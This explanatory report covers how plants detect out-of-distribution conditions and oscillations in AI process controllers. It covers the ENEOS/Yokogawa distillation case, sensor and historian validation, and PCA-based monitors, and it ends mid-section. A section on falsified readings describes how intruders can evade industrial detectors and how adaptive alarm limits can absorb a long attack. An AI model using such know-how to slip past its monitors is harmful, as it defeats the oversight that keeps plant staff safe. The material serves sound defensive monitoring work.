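# Detecting out-of-distribution behaviour and unstable oscillations in AI-driven process control

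## AI controllers in process plants

Process control is the automatic regulation of temperatures, pressures, flows and levels in plants that run continuously, such as refineries, chemical works and large cooling systems. Conventional controllers with fixed formulas do most of this work. A few plants now give part of it to an AI controller, a learned model that chooses targets or valve positions. Plant conditions can become so unlike the model's training data that there are no grounds to trust its outputs, and the controller's own adjustments can make the process oscillate. In either case, the plant has to switch from the AI controller to a conventional controller or a person, preferably well before a safety system shuts everything down.

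### A level, a valve and the systems around them

Liquid flows into a tank at the top and leaves through a valve at the bottom. A sensor measures the level, and a controller compares the measurement with a target and opens or closes the valve to reduce the difference. The sensor, controller and valve make up a control loop. Engineers call the target the setpoint, the level the process variable, and the command to the valve the controller output (or manipulated variable).

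The standard industrial controller for such a loop is the PID controller, short for proportional, integral and derivative. It adds three corrections to the valve's resting position u₀:

u = u₀ + Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

Here e is the error, defined as level minus setpoint because opening the outlet valve lowers the level. The gains Kp, Ki and Kd set how strongly the controller responds to the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. Suppose the setpoint is 50%, the valve rests at 40% open, and the level has climbed steadily from 50% to 54% over four minutes. With Kp = 2, Ki = 0.2 per minute and Kd = 1 minute, the present error of 4 points adds 8 points of valve opening. The error has averaged 2 points over the four minutes, so its accumulated sum is 8 point-minutes, which adds 1.6 points. The climb of 1 point a minute adds 1 more, and the valve moves to 50.6% open.

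According to Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of plant control systems, PID control is weak when several disturbances, such as weather and changing raw material, arrive together, and when targets change often. Many plants therefore add advanced process control (APC), which uses a mathematical model to predict how the process will respond and sends setpoints to the PID loops. Yokogawa says APC copes poorly with rapid vaporisation, large changes in composition and changes in the machinery. Where both methods fall short, an operator moves the valves by hand.

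A distributed control system (DCS), the plant's main set of control computers, runs the ordinary control loops and the operators' screens. A database called the historian stores time-stamped measurements, which are often used to train AI models. PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) describes training Yokogawa's AI controller on a simulator that deep learning builds from two years of process history. The safety instrumented system is separate equipment that shuts the process down when a physical limit is reached, such as a tank level of 90%. Plants also have interlocks, fixed rules that block an action unless certain conditions hold.

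### Three positions for an AI

Yokogawa distinguishes AI that advises operators, AI that enters setpoints for existing loops, and AI that sets the valves itself. The AI's role largely determines how its mistakes can affect the process.

An advisory model proposes a value and an operator decides whether to enter it. The main danger is a bad recommendation that the operator accepts, perhaps because the previous few hundred were good. An oscillation is still possible if operators enter every recommendation faithfully, since the loop then closes through a person, but it would be slow and someone would be watching. The chemical company Evonik and its partner Siemens plan to begin new functions in "observe/advisory modes" and move to closed-loop action later, according to Chemical Processing's *What Does It Take to Deploy Autonomous Control in a Chemical Plant?*

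In shadow mode, a still more cautious variant, software logs the controller's advice and nobody acts on it. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, describe a learned controller for hotel chilled-water valves that runs this way on 104 units. They state that its effect on comfort and energy in a real building is not yet established. Because the advice never reaches the plant, the log cannot show an oscillation that the controller would cause if it were in charge.

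*A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) puts PID loops in a foundational "regulatory" layer and setpoint scheduling in a layer above it. When an AI controller works in the upper layer, the PID loops still correct fast disturbances, but they will also hold a tank steadily at a poorly chosen level if the AI sets one. If the AI changes setpoints too often or by too much, the loops never settle, and several of them can begin to oscillate slowly together.

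Some designers choose this division of labour for reliability. In *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gu (2026) has a learned agent find good operating parameters and a tuned PID controller carry them out, though only in the Industrial Benchmark simulation. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) describes a test on real equipment, where a learned controller made a decision every 180 seconds, using storage commands such as charge, idle and discharge. It ran stably both in simulation and on the plant. The real runs began from different states, so they allow only a rough comparison with the rule-based controller.

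In direct control, the model's output sets the valve position, with no PID loop between the model and the process. Whether the control loop settles or oscillates depends on what the model learned. Most such controllers use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error which actions earn the best score. Bloor and colleagues note that standard formulations of reinforcement learning do not inherently address closed-loop stability guarantees, which classical control engineers expect.

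Fixed limits around the model partly compensate for this. In the hotel design, the valve command can change by at most 10 percentage points per five-minute cycle, another rule makes it hold its position for three cycles, and no learned component can loosen either rule. These limits slow down a bad decision but do not stop an oscillation, because the command can alternately rise and fall by 10 points indefinitely, with the required hold between moves, without breaking either rule.

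### The ENEOS Materials column

The best-documented case of direct control is a distillation column at Yokkaichi in Japan, which belonged to the chemical company JSR until ENEOS Materials took over the business in April 2022. The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. It runs on waste heat from elsewhere in the plant, supplemented with steam. The liquid level has to stay steady to maintain quality, but rain and changes in air temperature keep disturbing it. Staff had tried and failed to automate two key valves with the DCS and with APC, so operators adjusted them by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which reports on a 2026 conference talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials.

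The project began in August 2020. Yokogawa supplied FKDPP (Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming), a reinforcement-learning algorithm it had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The algorithm learned on a simulator, never on the running plant, and needed only about 30 learning trials, according to a Yokogawa vice president writing in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*. Accounts differ on how the simulator was built. In 2022 Yokogawa described a plant model generated from design information, while the 2026 account describes a dynamic simulator built with actual plant data. Yokogawa may well have used both, but the difference matters because the simulator determines which conditions the controller was trained on.

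Engineers then ran the model against past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong, and against live data. They also asked veteran operators whether its instructions were acceptable. When the engineers could not explain its behaviour, or saw no clear energy benefit, they sent it back for more training. For the next six months the model only made recommendations, which operators reviewed before typing the settings they accepted into the DCS.

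Direct control ran for 35 days (840 hours), from January 17 to February 21, 2022, and ended because scheduled maintenance was due. The companies had set 30 days as the threshold for success. They report no manual takeover and no off-specification product. However, in Yokogawa's undated case study *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The moves turned out to be fine, but operators have no obvious way to tell whether an unfamiliar move is a good idea or a sign that the model is outside the conditions it was trained for. This is a large part of the reason to use a detector that does not depend on intuition.

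The controller resumed after the maintenance shutdown and handled a year in which outside temperatures varied by about 40°C and the feedstock changed daily. ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) put the saving in steam and carbon dioxide at 40%, measured against the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level rather than the plant's total steam use. The model holds the level within ±5% of its target, though the staff would like ±2%. By the 2026 talk, the system had been in routine use for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, and Sakura said there had been no model-related problems.

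In its 2023 release, Yokogawa cited as a sign of robustness that the same model stayed in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown. According to the case study, however, a new, more stable version started up in April 2022, straight after the shutdown that ended the 35-day run. These accounts can both be true if they refer to different shutdowns or different changes, but together they are weak evidence that a model will keep working after a change to its plant without being updated.

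Rule-based limits constrained the AI's outputs, and the DCS alarms, interlocks and other safety systems stayed active throughout. Operators could stop the AI and return to conventional DCS operation, in which they had set these two valves by hand. In Sakura's words, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The 2022 release also mentions planned responses to a malfunction of the AI system but does not describe them. None of the companies' accounts describes an automatic test of whether the model was still competent, so people seem to have made that judgement.

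All of these figures come from ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's 2026 coverage. Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?* carries no sponsorship label, but it relies on a Yokogawa consultant for its report that the system was still running in December 2025. The same consultant said that plants still need a human in the loop in case the AI controls go "haywire". Four years of operation is hard to fake and is some evidence that the system works, but it covers only one column with two valves. Because the companies report no failures, the case also provides no failure data for testing a detector.

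### Other plants under direct control

In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger installation at the Fadhili gas plant of Aramco, the Saudi oil company. Several coordinated FKDPP agents there control the removal of acid gas from natural gas. The companies again trained the agents on a simulator and connected them to the existing DCS to use its safety functions, then extended the AI's control in three phases. In early results, use of amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gas) and steam fell by 10 to 15%, and power use fell by about 5%. These are Yokogawa's own figures, published while evaluation was still under way.

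The technique has since become a commercial product. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), a Japanese press release, announced that AI functions would be standard in its DCS from November 19, 2026. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a machine-written French news summary, adds that the AI runs as a block inside the field control station, which also runs the conventional loops, and that operators follow it on their usual screens like a PID loop. This design should make it simpler to switch between AI and conventional control, but it also makes an AI controller look on screen much like a controller whose behaviour engineers can calculate.

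Cooling is the other main field. Google has put learned control into its data centres, and the Chinese firm Shendu Zhikong sells closed-loop AI control for data centres and chip factories. In an interview for 经济参考报's *深度智控* (2026), the firm's founder, Li Hui, claims that an early data-centre project improved efficiency by 22 to 28%. Li also argues that training the model together with physical equations keeps its outputs from violating physical laws, even with few sensors. That would rule out some absurd predictions, but the controller could still send a wrong valve command that is physically possible.

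### Why a safety trip comes too late

Data are out-of-distribution (OOD) when they are unlike the data or plant behaviour on which the AI controller was trained. The obvious case is a reading outside the training range, such as a summer temperature higher than any in the historian. A combination of ordinary readings can also be new, such as a high feed flow with a low steam flow. The plant itself can also change, so that the same valve movement has a different effect.

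An AI controller can itself create out-of-distribution conditions. Ali and colleagues trained the first version of their hotel controller on a simulator derived from building logs. The old controller had opened valves when rooms were hot, so open valves were correlated with hot rooms in the logs. For some units, the simulator reproduced this correlation instead of the valve's cooling effect. A policy trained from scratch in the simulator drifted into situations that the logs did not cover, and every remedy that worked pulled it back towards the recorded data.

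An oscillation is a repeated swing of a process variable around its target. In the tank, a controller that reacts too strongly opens the valve too far, the level falls below 50%, the controller closes the valve too far, and the level rises past 50% again. A check for unusual data may miss this cycle because each reading can be familiar on its own.

A safety instrumented system reacts to physical limits and is not designed to detect out-of-distribution behaviour or unstable oscillations in an AI controller. Suppose a tank has a high-level trip at 90%, and an unfamiliar feedstock leads the AI controller to close the outlet too far, so that the level rises from 50% by 2 percentage points a minute. The trip occurs after 20 minutes. Until then the level is within limits even though the controller's action is already wrong, and an operator or a PID loop could take over with the plant still running.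 Official guidance on AI in industrial control also recommends having a way to revert to non-AI control.

An oscillation may never trip the safety system. If a tank's level swings between 30% and 70%, the safety system correctly does nothing, while the valve wears and product quality varies. The swing also leaves less margin for ordinary disturbances. A surge that adds 25 points would raise a steady tank from 50% to a harmless 75%, but at the top of the swing it would raise the level to 95% and shut the plant down.

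## Testing whether sensor and historian readings are valid

If a tank's level transmitter sticks at 54%, an AI controller keeps acting as if the level were 54%, whatever the true level is. Incoming readings therefore need testing before the controller uses them. The tests establish only whether a reading is a believable measurement, and a valid reading can still be out-of-distribution.

### Checks on one sensor at a time

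A range check rejects values that the instrument or the process cannot produce, such as a tank level of 130%. It catches broken wires and failed electronics, which often push a signal to one end of its scale or beyond, but it misses any wrong value that is within the possible range.

Engineers can tighten the limits with statistics. The usual rule flags a reading x when |x − μ| > 3σ, where μ is the mean of past readings and σ their standard deviation. Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues (2022), in *Data Quality Over Quantity*, warn that this rule may fail in a plant with several operating modes, and they show a combustion-air flow with four modes. Suppose a unit runs half the time at 100 tonnes an hour and half at 60, with a standard deviation of 2 in each mode. The pooled mean is 80 and the pooled standard deviation about 20, so the limits lie near 20 and 140. The rule would miss a faulty reading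 of 80, which neither mode produces, because it equals the pooled mean. Separate limits for each mode (94 to 106 and 54 to 66) would catch it, but they would also flag every genuine move from one mode to the other.

A rate-of-change check flags readings that change too fast to be real. *The Impact of Data Compression in Real-Time and Historical Data Acquisition Systems* (Faqehi, Alhuraib and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a boiler temperature reading that rises from 0°C to 100°C within two seconds. The check misses slow drift. A level sensor that loses 1 point a day is 10 points wrong after ten days, but no single change is fast enough to be flagged. The check also has to divide each change by the actual time between readings, since a level can really change by 20 points during a ten-minute gap in the data.

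Real measurements nearly always jitter a little, so a value that stays exactly the same for a long time suggests a stuck instrument or a dead data link. The time limit for this check depends on the signal's resolution, because a signal rounded to whole percentages can show 50 for an hour while the level moves by half a point. A noise check compares a reading's recent scatter with its normal scatter. Siang and colleagues mention that pressure taps, the small openings that connect a pressure instrument to the process, can plug up through fouling or cold. A partly plugged tap may pass slow changes but damp fast ones, so that the noise falls from a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.1 while the value still varies plausibly. Only the noise check catches that fault. Neither check catches a sensor with a constant bias and normal noise, and a smoothing filter in the DCS can remove the noise before the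 check runs.

Control systems can also attach a quality flag to each sample, such as "good" or "bad". The flag covers faults that the instrument or the network can detect, such as a lost connection, so a miscalibrated transmitter sends wrong values flagged as good. The flag also doesn't help if the software that feeds the AI controller passes on the value without the flag.

A reading is stale when its age, calculated from its timestamp, exceeds a set limit, perhaps three normal sampling intervals. This calculation requires accurate clocks, and Siang and colleagues note that equipment from different vendors often keeps its own time. If a level is rising by 2 points a minute, a three-minute clock error pairs each flow reading with a level that is off by 6 points, even though both instruments measure correctly. The mismatch can be larger for laboratory results. A sample may leave the pipe at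 10:00 and its result arrive at 14:00, and pairing that result with the 14:00 temperatures will train a model on a false relationship. In many plants, operators flip a switch to mark the sampling time, and they can flip it too early or too late.

### What the historian does to the data

The historian data used to train a model can differ from the live signal, mainly because of compression, which historians introduced when disk space was expensive. *The impact of compression on data-driven process analyses* (Thornhill, Shoukat Choudhury and Shah, 2004) describes a common method called the swinging door. The historian stores one value and places two pivots, the same fixed distance above and below it. From each pivot it draws a line, or door, so that all later readings fall between the two. New readings push the doors further open. Once the doors open wider than parallel, the historian stores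 the last reading before that point and starts again from there. It discards the readings between the stored values and, when queried later, fills the gap with a straight line.

The compression factor is the number of original values divided by the number stored. Thornhill and colleagues tested the method on three uncompressed flow records from BP, each nearly three hours of ten-second samples. One record contained an oscillation with a period of about 20 samples. At a compression factor of 10, the reconstructed signal missed some of the swings because its straight segments were, on average, longer than half a cycle. Compression also shifted the mean and reduced the variance. As a rule of thumb, the team recommends using only data with a factor of 3 or less, and even then with caution. In an archive from the chemical company Celanese Canada, they found factors as high as 93.8, and only five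 of the 21 signals were within that limit.

Engineers can detect compression in data they did not collect. Readings interpolated along a straight line have a second difference, y(i+1) − 2y(i) + y(i−1), of zero. If 900 of 1,000 readings have a zero second difference, roughly 100 are original values and the compression factor is about 10. The estimate is too low when the query uses a longer interval than the original sampling. For example, if 5 of 120 ten-second samples are stored, the true factor is 24, but the same trend retrieved once a minute has only 20 values and appears to have a factor of 4.

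Storage is now cheap, and Siang and colleagues report that many plants have switched compression off. Older data in the same historian may still be compressed, so a model trained on a decade of data may have learned from both compressed and uncompressed records but will receive only uncompressed data in live use. Some plants also keep old compression settings out of habit. Control Global describes a customary setting of 1%, under which the historian records any smaller change as a flat line. A frozen-value check tuned on such an archive would have to tolerate long flat stretches, so it would be slow to detect a sensor that was actually stuck.

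Faqehi and colleagues at Saudi Aramco measured some of these effects, largely on simulated signals. Compression understated the standard deviation by 8%, and overly aggressive settings removed 35% of brief anomalies. Three-sigma limits calculated from data with that 8% error sit at only 2.76 true standard deviations. For normally distributed noise, this raises the false alarm rate from about 2.7 to 5.8 per thousand readings. With one reading every ten seconds, that means 50 false alarms a day instead of 23.

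Compression had mixed effects on learned models. On a temperature signal, it cut the mean absolute error of a linear regression from 0.20 to 0.04 but raised that of a classical time-series model (ARMA) from 0.23 to 0.70. The improvement is probably the more misleading result, because the compressed signal consists of straight lines, which are easier to predict than the live signal.

Interpolation can also give a model information that it will not have in live operation. If the historian stored a level of 50% at 10:00 and 60% at 10:10, a linear query returns 55% for 10:05, which depends on a reading taken five minutes later. Holding the last stored value avoids this problem but turns a smooth rise into steps. Software that reads only the points written to disk can also lag behind the plant. GE's *Notes on Collector and Archive Compression* describes an archiver that holds the latest point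 and writes it to disk only after a later one departs from the trend.

Averaging reduces noise, but it can also hide real events. A one-minute average of six independent ten-second readings has about 2.4 times less noise (√6) than a single reading, so a model trained on averages receives much noisier inputs if it runs on single readings. A level that swings between 30% and 70% every ten minutes has an hourly average of 50%, the same as a tank holding steady at 50%.

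The surest remedy is to record exactly what the live controller receives and train later versions on that record. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in six other countries, already recommends logging the inputs and outputs of AI components so that staff can oversee them. A new installation has no such log, so its engineers have to imitate the historian's processing on the live data or undo it in the training data as far as they can.

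### What an outage looks like to the model

Many models need a value for every input at every step, so when a sensor's data stop arriving, the software between the sensor and the model must supply one. Suppose the link to the level transmitter fails when the reading is 54% and the setpoint is 50%. If the software repeats the last good value, the level appears to stay 4 points too high whatever the controller does. The PID controller described earlier, with Ki = 0.2 per minute, would open the outlet by a further 8 points over ten minutes (0.2 × 4 × 10) while the real level fell. If the software sends zero instead, the same controller calculates an error of −50, closes the outlet completely and lets the tank fill. A learned controller's response in either case depends on whether its training included anything similar.

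A failed network switch can freeze all the readings at once. If the plant was running normally at that moment, the frozen readings pass range checks and agree with each other. Only checks that involve time will find the fault. These can test how old the readings are, whether they have stopped changing, or whether a heartbeat has stopped. A heartbeat is a counter that the DCS increases every second so that other computers can tell it is still sending.

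The outage also distorts the archived data. GE's historian can compress a run of bad-quality samples even when nobody has enabled compression, according to GE's *Collector and Archive Compression*. An hour-long gap might then be stored as a few records, and a query that ignores quality flags could interpolate a smooth ramp across it, so a model trained on the result would learn from a change that was never measured. Deleting every suspicious stretch is also risky, because a detector needs examples of process upsets. Siang and colleagues warn that a simple filter meant to remove shutdowns, such as one that drops all flows below a threshold, will remove upsets too.

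### Checks across several sensors

Comparing two instruments on the same tank reveals many faults that single-sensor checks miss. If two level sensors each have a standard error of 0.5 points, their difference has a standard error of about 0.7, and a gap of more than 2 points should be investigated. The gap doesn't show which sensor is wrong, but with a third sensor the plant can use the middle value and ignore one bad instrument. Extra sensors help less when they share a point of failure, such as a single pressure tap that plugs and distorts all their readings.

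Siang and colleagues advise that a model is unlikely to need both sensors in a redundant pair as inputs, because every extra input is another point of failure. That is reasonable for the AI controller, but the spare sensor is still worth keeping for validation.

Where no duplicate exists, conservation of mass can take its place. Suppose a column splits its feed into two product streams. The meters show 100 tonnes an hour for the feed, and 60 and 36 for the products. The imbalance is

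r = 100 − 60 − 36 = 4 tonnes an hour

Meters are never exact, so r is rarely zero. If the meters' standard errors are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4 and the errors are independent, the standard error of r is √(1.0² + 0.6² + 0.4²) ≈ 1.23. The imbalance is 3.2 times that, and chance alone would produce one at least this large about once in 850 checks. A meter is probably wrong, unless material is leaking out or building up inside. Build-up is easy to overlook because the level may rise slowly. If the bottom of the column holds 50 tonnes when full, a level that rises by 0.1 percentage points a minute stores 3 tonnes an hour, which accounts for most of the imbalance.

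Data reconciliation adjusts the readings as little as possible so that the balance closes. It divides the imbalance among the meters in proportion to their squared standard errors, so the least accurate readings change most. Here the feed comes down by 4 × 1.00/1.52 = 2.63 to 97.37, and the products go up by 0.95 and 0.42 to 60.95 and 36.42. This works well for small random errors. If one meter has failed, reconciliation spreads its error over the two working meters, so engineers should test for such a gross error first. A single balance cannot identify the faulty meter, because a fault in any of the three can produce the same r. A second balance can narrow down the possibilities. For example, if the 36-tonne stream flows on to another unit whose inlet meter shows 36.2, the fault is more likely to be in one of the other two meters.

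Compressed historian data can also distort this calculation. Thornhill and colleagues found that compression shifted a signal's mean by only a few percent of its standard deviation, but leak detection depends on small shifts in the mean, so an engineer could mistake the effect of compression for a leak. They recommend calculating balances from the original data. Larger plants extend cross-checks to dozens of variables with multivariate distance tests, which measure how unusual a whole set of readings is.

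### How feedback hides a faulty sensor

A controller can mask a fault in the sensor it depends on. In the earlier tank example, the setpoint is 50% and the outlet valve is 40% open. If the level sensor drifts downwards by 1 point a day, the controller closes the outlet slightly each time the reading dips below 50%, and the level rises until the reading is back at 50%. After ten days the sensor reads 10 points low, so the screen shows 50% while the tank is at 60%, which is 10 points closer to the trip at 90%.

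The reading passes every single-sensor check because it lies in the middle of its range, moves slowly, has its usual noise and carries a good quality flag. The valve position does change, but only slightly. If flow through the valve is proportional to its opening times the square root of the level, the valve needs to be only 40 × √(50/60) ≈ 36.5% open to pass the same flow from a fuller tank. Ordinary changes in throughput can easily hide a shift of 3.5 points over ten days. The mass balance doesn't reveal the problem either, because a tank that holds 50 tonnes gains 5 tonnes in ten days, or 0.02 tonnes an hour, which is far below the error of the flow meters.

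An AI controller that only chooses setpoints has the same weakness, because the PID loops below it conceal the change. One remedy is to monitor the controller output as closely as the reading and check whether a 36.5% opening makes sense at the present flow. This check requires a model of the plant, whose residuals (differences between measured and predicted values) can reveal the change. A simpler remedy is to use a second level gauge outside the loop.

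Feedback also distorts the relationships that cross-checks rely on. In a distillation column, sending more condensed liquid back down the column (reflux) makes the top product purer. Siang and colleagues retell an example in which plant records showed the opposite, because operators and the controller had increased reflux whenever purity fell. The hotel simulator described earlier had much the same problem. A check built on such correlations reflects the behaviour of the controller that was running when the historian collected the data. If an AI controller takes over and acts differently, the correlations can change, and the check can raise alarms even though every sensor is working correctly.

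### Deliberately falsified readings

Sensors usually fail by accident, but someone with access to a plant's network might change the readings. Most of the evidence on detecting such tampering comes from test beds, small installations on which researchers stage attacks and record the results. The best known is SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a six-stage treatment plant in Singapore. Its dataset contains seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks, according to *PhaseNet++* (2026). The dataset from WADI, a related water-distribution test bed, has 123 variables and covers 14 days of normal operation and two days with attacks. HAI combines real equipment with simulated power generation and includes 50 attack scenarios. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) reports that about 12% of the data is anomalous in SWaT, 6% in WADI and 4% in HAI.

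Many detectors learn what normal operation looks like and flag departures from it. *SoK* (Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues, 2023), a review of 609 papers on industrial intrusion detection, describes one that extracts rules from normal data. For a tank, a rule might be that the inlet valve is open only when the level is below the maximum. Such a rule detects an attack by its physical effect, however the intruder got in, and would also catch some accidental faults.

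The usual score for these detectors is F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of alarms that are correct and recall R is the share of attack time that the detector flags. A detector in *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reached an F1 of 0.832 on SWaT and 0.615 on WADI, where some falsified values are hard to tell from ordinary noise. An attacker who knows the plant and its detectors may avoid detection altogether.

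Many earlier papers report higher scores, often because they used a scoring rule called point adjustment. If a detector raises an alarm at any point during an attack, the rule counts the whole attack as detected. This has some justification because, as *Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* (2022) says, operators care whether a detector caught the event, not how many times the score crossed the threshold. But the rule greatly inflates scores when attacks are long. Suppose a program flags 1% of all seconds at random and each attack lasts 1,000 seconds. It will almost certainly flag at least one second of every attack. If attacks fill 12% of the recording, recall is close to 1, precision is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.01 × 0.88) ≈ 0.93, and F1 is about 0.96.

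In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021), Kim and colleagues showed that, with point adjustment, random scores earned an F1 of 0.969 on SWaT and 0.965 on WADI, both real datasets. Without it, they earned 0.216 and 0.109, about the same as flagging every moment of the recording. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) gives an example in which point adjustment raises the F1 of a single set of predictions from 0.32 to 0.85. Point adjustment also gives full credit for an alarm in the last second of an hour-long attack, which is too late to help a plant decide when to stop an AI controller. Adjusted scores from older papers are therefore poor evidence that a detector would help.

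Newer scoring measures are better, but researchers can still misuse some of them. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested eleven replacement measures with random scores on six benchmarks, none of them SWaT. A single random run did not greatly inflate any measure, but keeping only the best of several runs quickly inflated some. On one measure, the best of three random runs scored within 10% of the best real detector on a quarter of the series in the main benchmark. Measures based on precision and recall were mostly robust to this selection.

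Even when a detector is scored fairly, its alarm limit can be hard to set. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, ran five detectors on SWaT, WADI and HAI without point adjustment. They set each alarm limit to flag 1% of the normal training data. On SWaT, four of the five detectors then flagged between 78% and 80% of the normal test data, and the fifth, which builds its rules from normal operation, flagged 1.3%. An AI controller that handed over control at every alarm from one of those four would rarely be in control during normal operation. The plant's normal behaviour, as these detectors measured it, had evidently shifted between the two recordings, though the study does not identify the physical cause.

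Recalculating the limit from recent hours greatly helped one of the four detectors, whose false alarms fell to 3.3% of normal data while it still caught 71% of attack time. But learning from recent data can make an attack part of what counts as normal. One SWaT attack lasts ten hours, and hourly updates partly absorbed it into the normal reference. For one detector, the probability that a random attack moment scored higher than a random normal one fell from 0.814 to 0.771. Pausing the updates while alarms were frequent raised it to 0.802.

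It is hard to say how far these results carry over to a refinery or a distillation column. Lamberts and colleagues found that researchers test their detectors on an average of only 1.3 datasets per paper and that plant operators rarely supply their own data.

Measurements that travel by an independent path, such as a gauge that an operator reads beside the tank or a sensor wired to separate equipment, avoid much of this uncertainty. When two transmitters report through the same network and historian, a single intruder, failed switch or bad setting can make both readings wrong. CISA recommends training staff to check AI outputs against alternative sensors, such as vibration, temperature and voltage readings, and against their own senses. In the tank with the drifting sensor, an operator who saw 60% on a sight glass would discover a fault that had passed every automatic check for ten days.

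## Measuring how far plant data lie from the training data

In a distillation column, feed flow and steam flow normally rise and fall together, because more feed needs more heat. If the feed is high while the steam is low, but both meters work and both readings are well inside their usual ranges, every check on an individual sensor passes. The combination may still be absent from the AI controller's training data, and detecting this requires a score calculated from both readings together.

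### A distance that allows for correlation

Suppose engineers standardise the two flows (subtract each one's mean and divide by its standard deviation) and find a correlation of 0.9 between them in the training data. In two new pairs of readings, (2, 2) and (2, −2), each reading is 2 standard deviations from its mean, and both pairs are the same straight-line distance from the average, √8 ≈ 2.8.

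The difference appears along rotated axes. Let s = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and d = (x₁ − x₂)/√2. In the training data s varies a lot, with a variance of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, while d hardly varies, with a variance of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The two are uncorrelated, so a fair squared distance divides each square by its own variance and adds the results:

D² = s²/1.9 + d²/0.1

For (2, 2), s² is 8 and d is 0, so D² = 8/1.9 ≈ 4.2. For (2, −2), s is 0 and d² is 8, so D² = 8/0.1 = 80. With any number of sensors the same calculation is

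D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x holds the current readings, μ their training means and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much each sensor varies and how the sensors vary together. D is the Mahalanobis distance. If the data follow a normal distribution, D² for two sensors stays below 9.2 in 99% of normal readings. The pair (2, 2) passes, and (2, −2) exceeds the limit almost nine times over.

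In practice μ and Σ are estimates from a finite number of training samples, N. Statisticians then call the score Hotelling's T², and its limit has to be a little wider. Luna Villagómez and Mahalec (2024), in *Fault Detection and Identification Using a Novel Process Decomposition Algorithm*, use the standard formula for p sensors:

T²lim = p(N² − 1) / (N(N − p)) × F

Here F is the critical value of the F-distribution with p and N − p degrees of freedom. For two sensors, the 99% limit is 9.3 with 500 training samples and 13.3 with 20. A 99% limit flags one normal reading in a hundred, or about five a day if the plant records a sample every three minutes.

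### Principal component analysis as a monitor

With fifty sensors, the plain distance becomes too sensitive to small sensor changes. Two level gauges on one tank might agree to within 0.01 standard deviations throughout the training data. If a recalibration moves them 0.05 apart, that alone adds about (0.05/0.01)² = 25 to D², even though the process has not changed.

Principal component analysis (PCA) separates the large movements that sensors share from the small variations that remain. It finds the direction in which the standardised training data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variance, and so on. Engineers keep the first few directions, called components, which together define a plane through the data. Blakely (2026) writes in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* that the method has been established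 in the process-control literature since the early 1990s and is still used on whole plants.

Each new set of readings x gets two scores:

T² = Σ tᵢ²/λᵢ

SPE = ‖x − x̂‖²

In the formula for T², tᵢ is the position of x along component i, λᵢ is the training variance along that component, and the sum runs over the components kept. In the formula for the squared prediction error, x̂ is the point on the plane nearest to x. T² measures how far the readings have moved within the plane, and the squared prediction error measures how far they lie off it.

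If engineers keep only the direction s in the two-flow example, the 99% limits are about 6.6 for T² and 0.66 for the squared prediction error.

| Readings | T² (limit 6.6) | Squared prediction error (limit 0.66) | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4.2 | 0 | normal |
| (5, 5) | 26 | 0 | usual relationship, unusual size |
| (2, −2) | 0 | 8 | broken relationship |

A monitor that tracked only T² would give the pair (2, −2) a perfect score, so a plant that drops components needs both.

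The number of components to keep is a matter of judgement. *Second-Order Component Analysis for Fault Detection* (2021) keeps 27 for a process with 52 variables, enough to retain 85% of the variance. Luna Villagómez and Mahalec keep all of them, because earlier work had found that some faults appear only in components with very little variance. T² then equals the full Mahalanobis distance and there is no prediction error left to measure, but T² is again overly sensitive.

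Textbook limits also assume normally distributed data, which a plant with several operating modes does not produce. A common alternative is to score data from a period of normal operation and set the limit at a high percentile of those scores. *Second-Order Component Analysis for Fault Detection* fits a smooth density curve to the scores before setting the limit. The scored data should be separate from the training data, since a model usually fits its training data better than later data.

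### Finding the suspect sensor

An operator can't tell where to look from a score of 80 alone. A contribution plot divides the score among the sensors and shows each sensor's share as a bar. For the squared prediction error, a sensor's contribution is its squared residual, (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)².

Two sensors that disagree get equal bars, so the plot can't show which one is faulty. Suppose there is a third sensor, each pair has a correlation of 0.9, and the readings are (2, 2, −2). A model with one component predicts the average, 0.67, for every sensor, which leaves residuals of 1.33, 1.33 and −2.67. The contributions are the squared residuals, 1.8, 1.8 and 7.1. The third sensor has two-thirds of the total, but the two working sensors still get a sixth each because the bad reading pulls the average away from theirs. In a larger model, this smearing can give a healthy sensor one of the largest bars.

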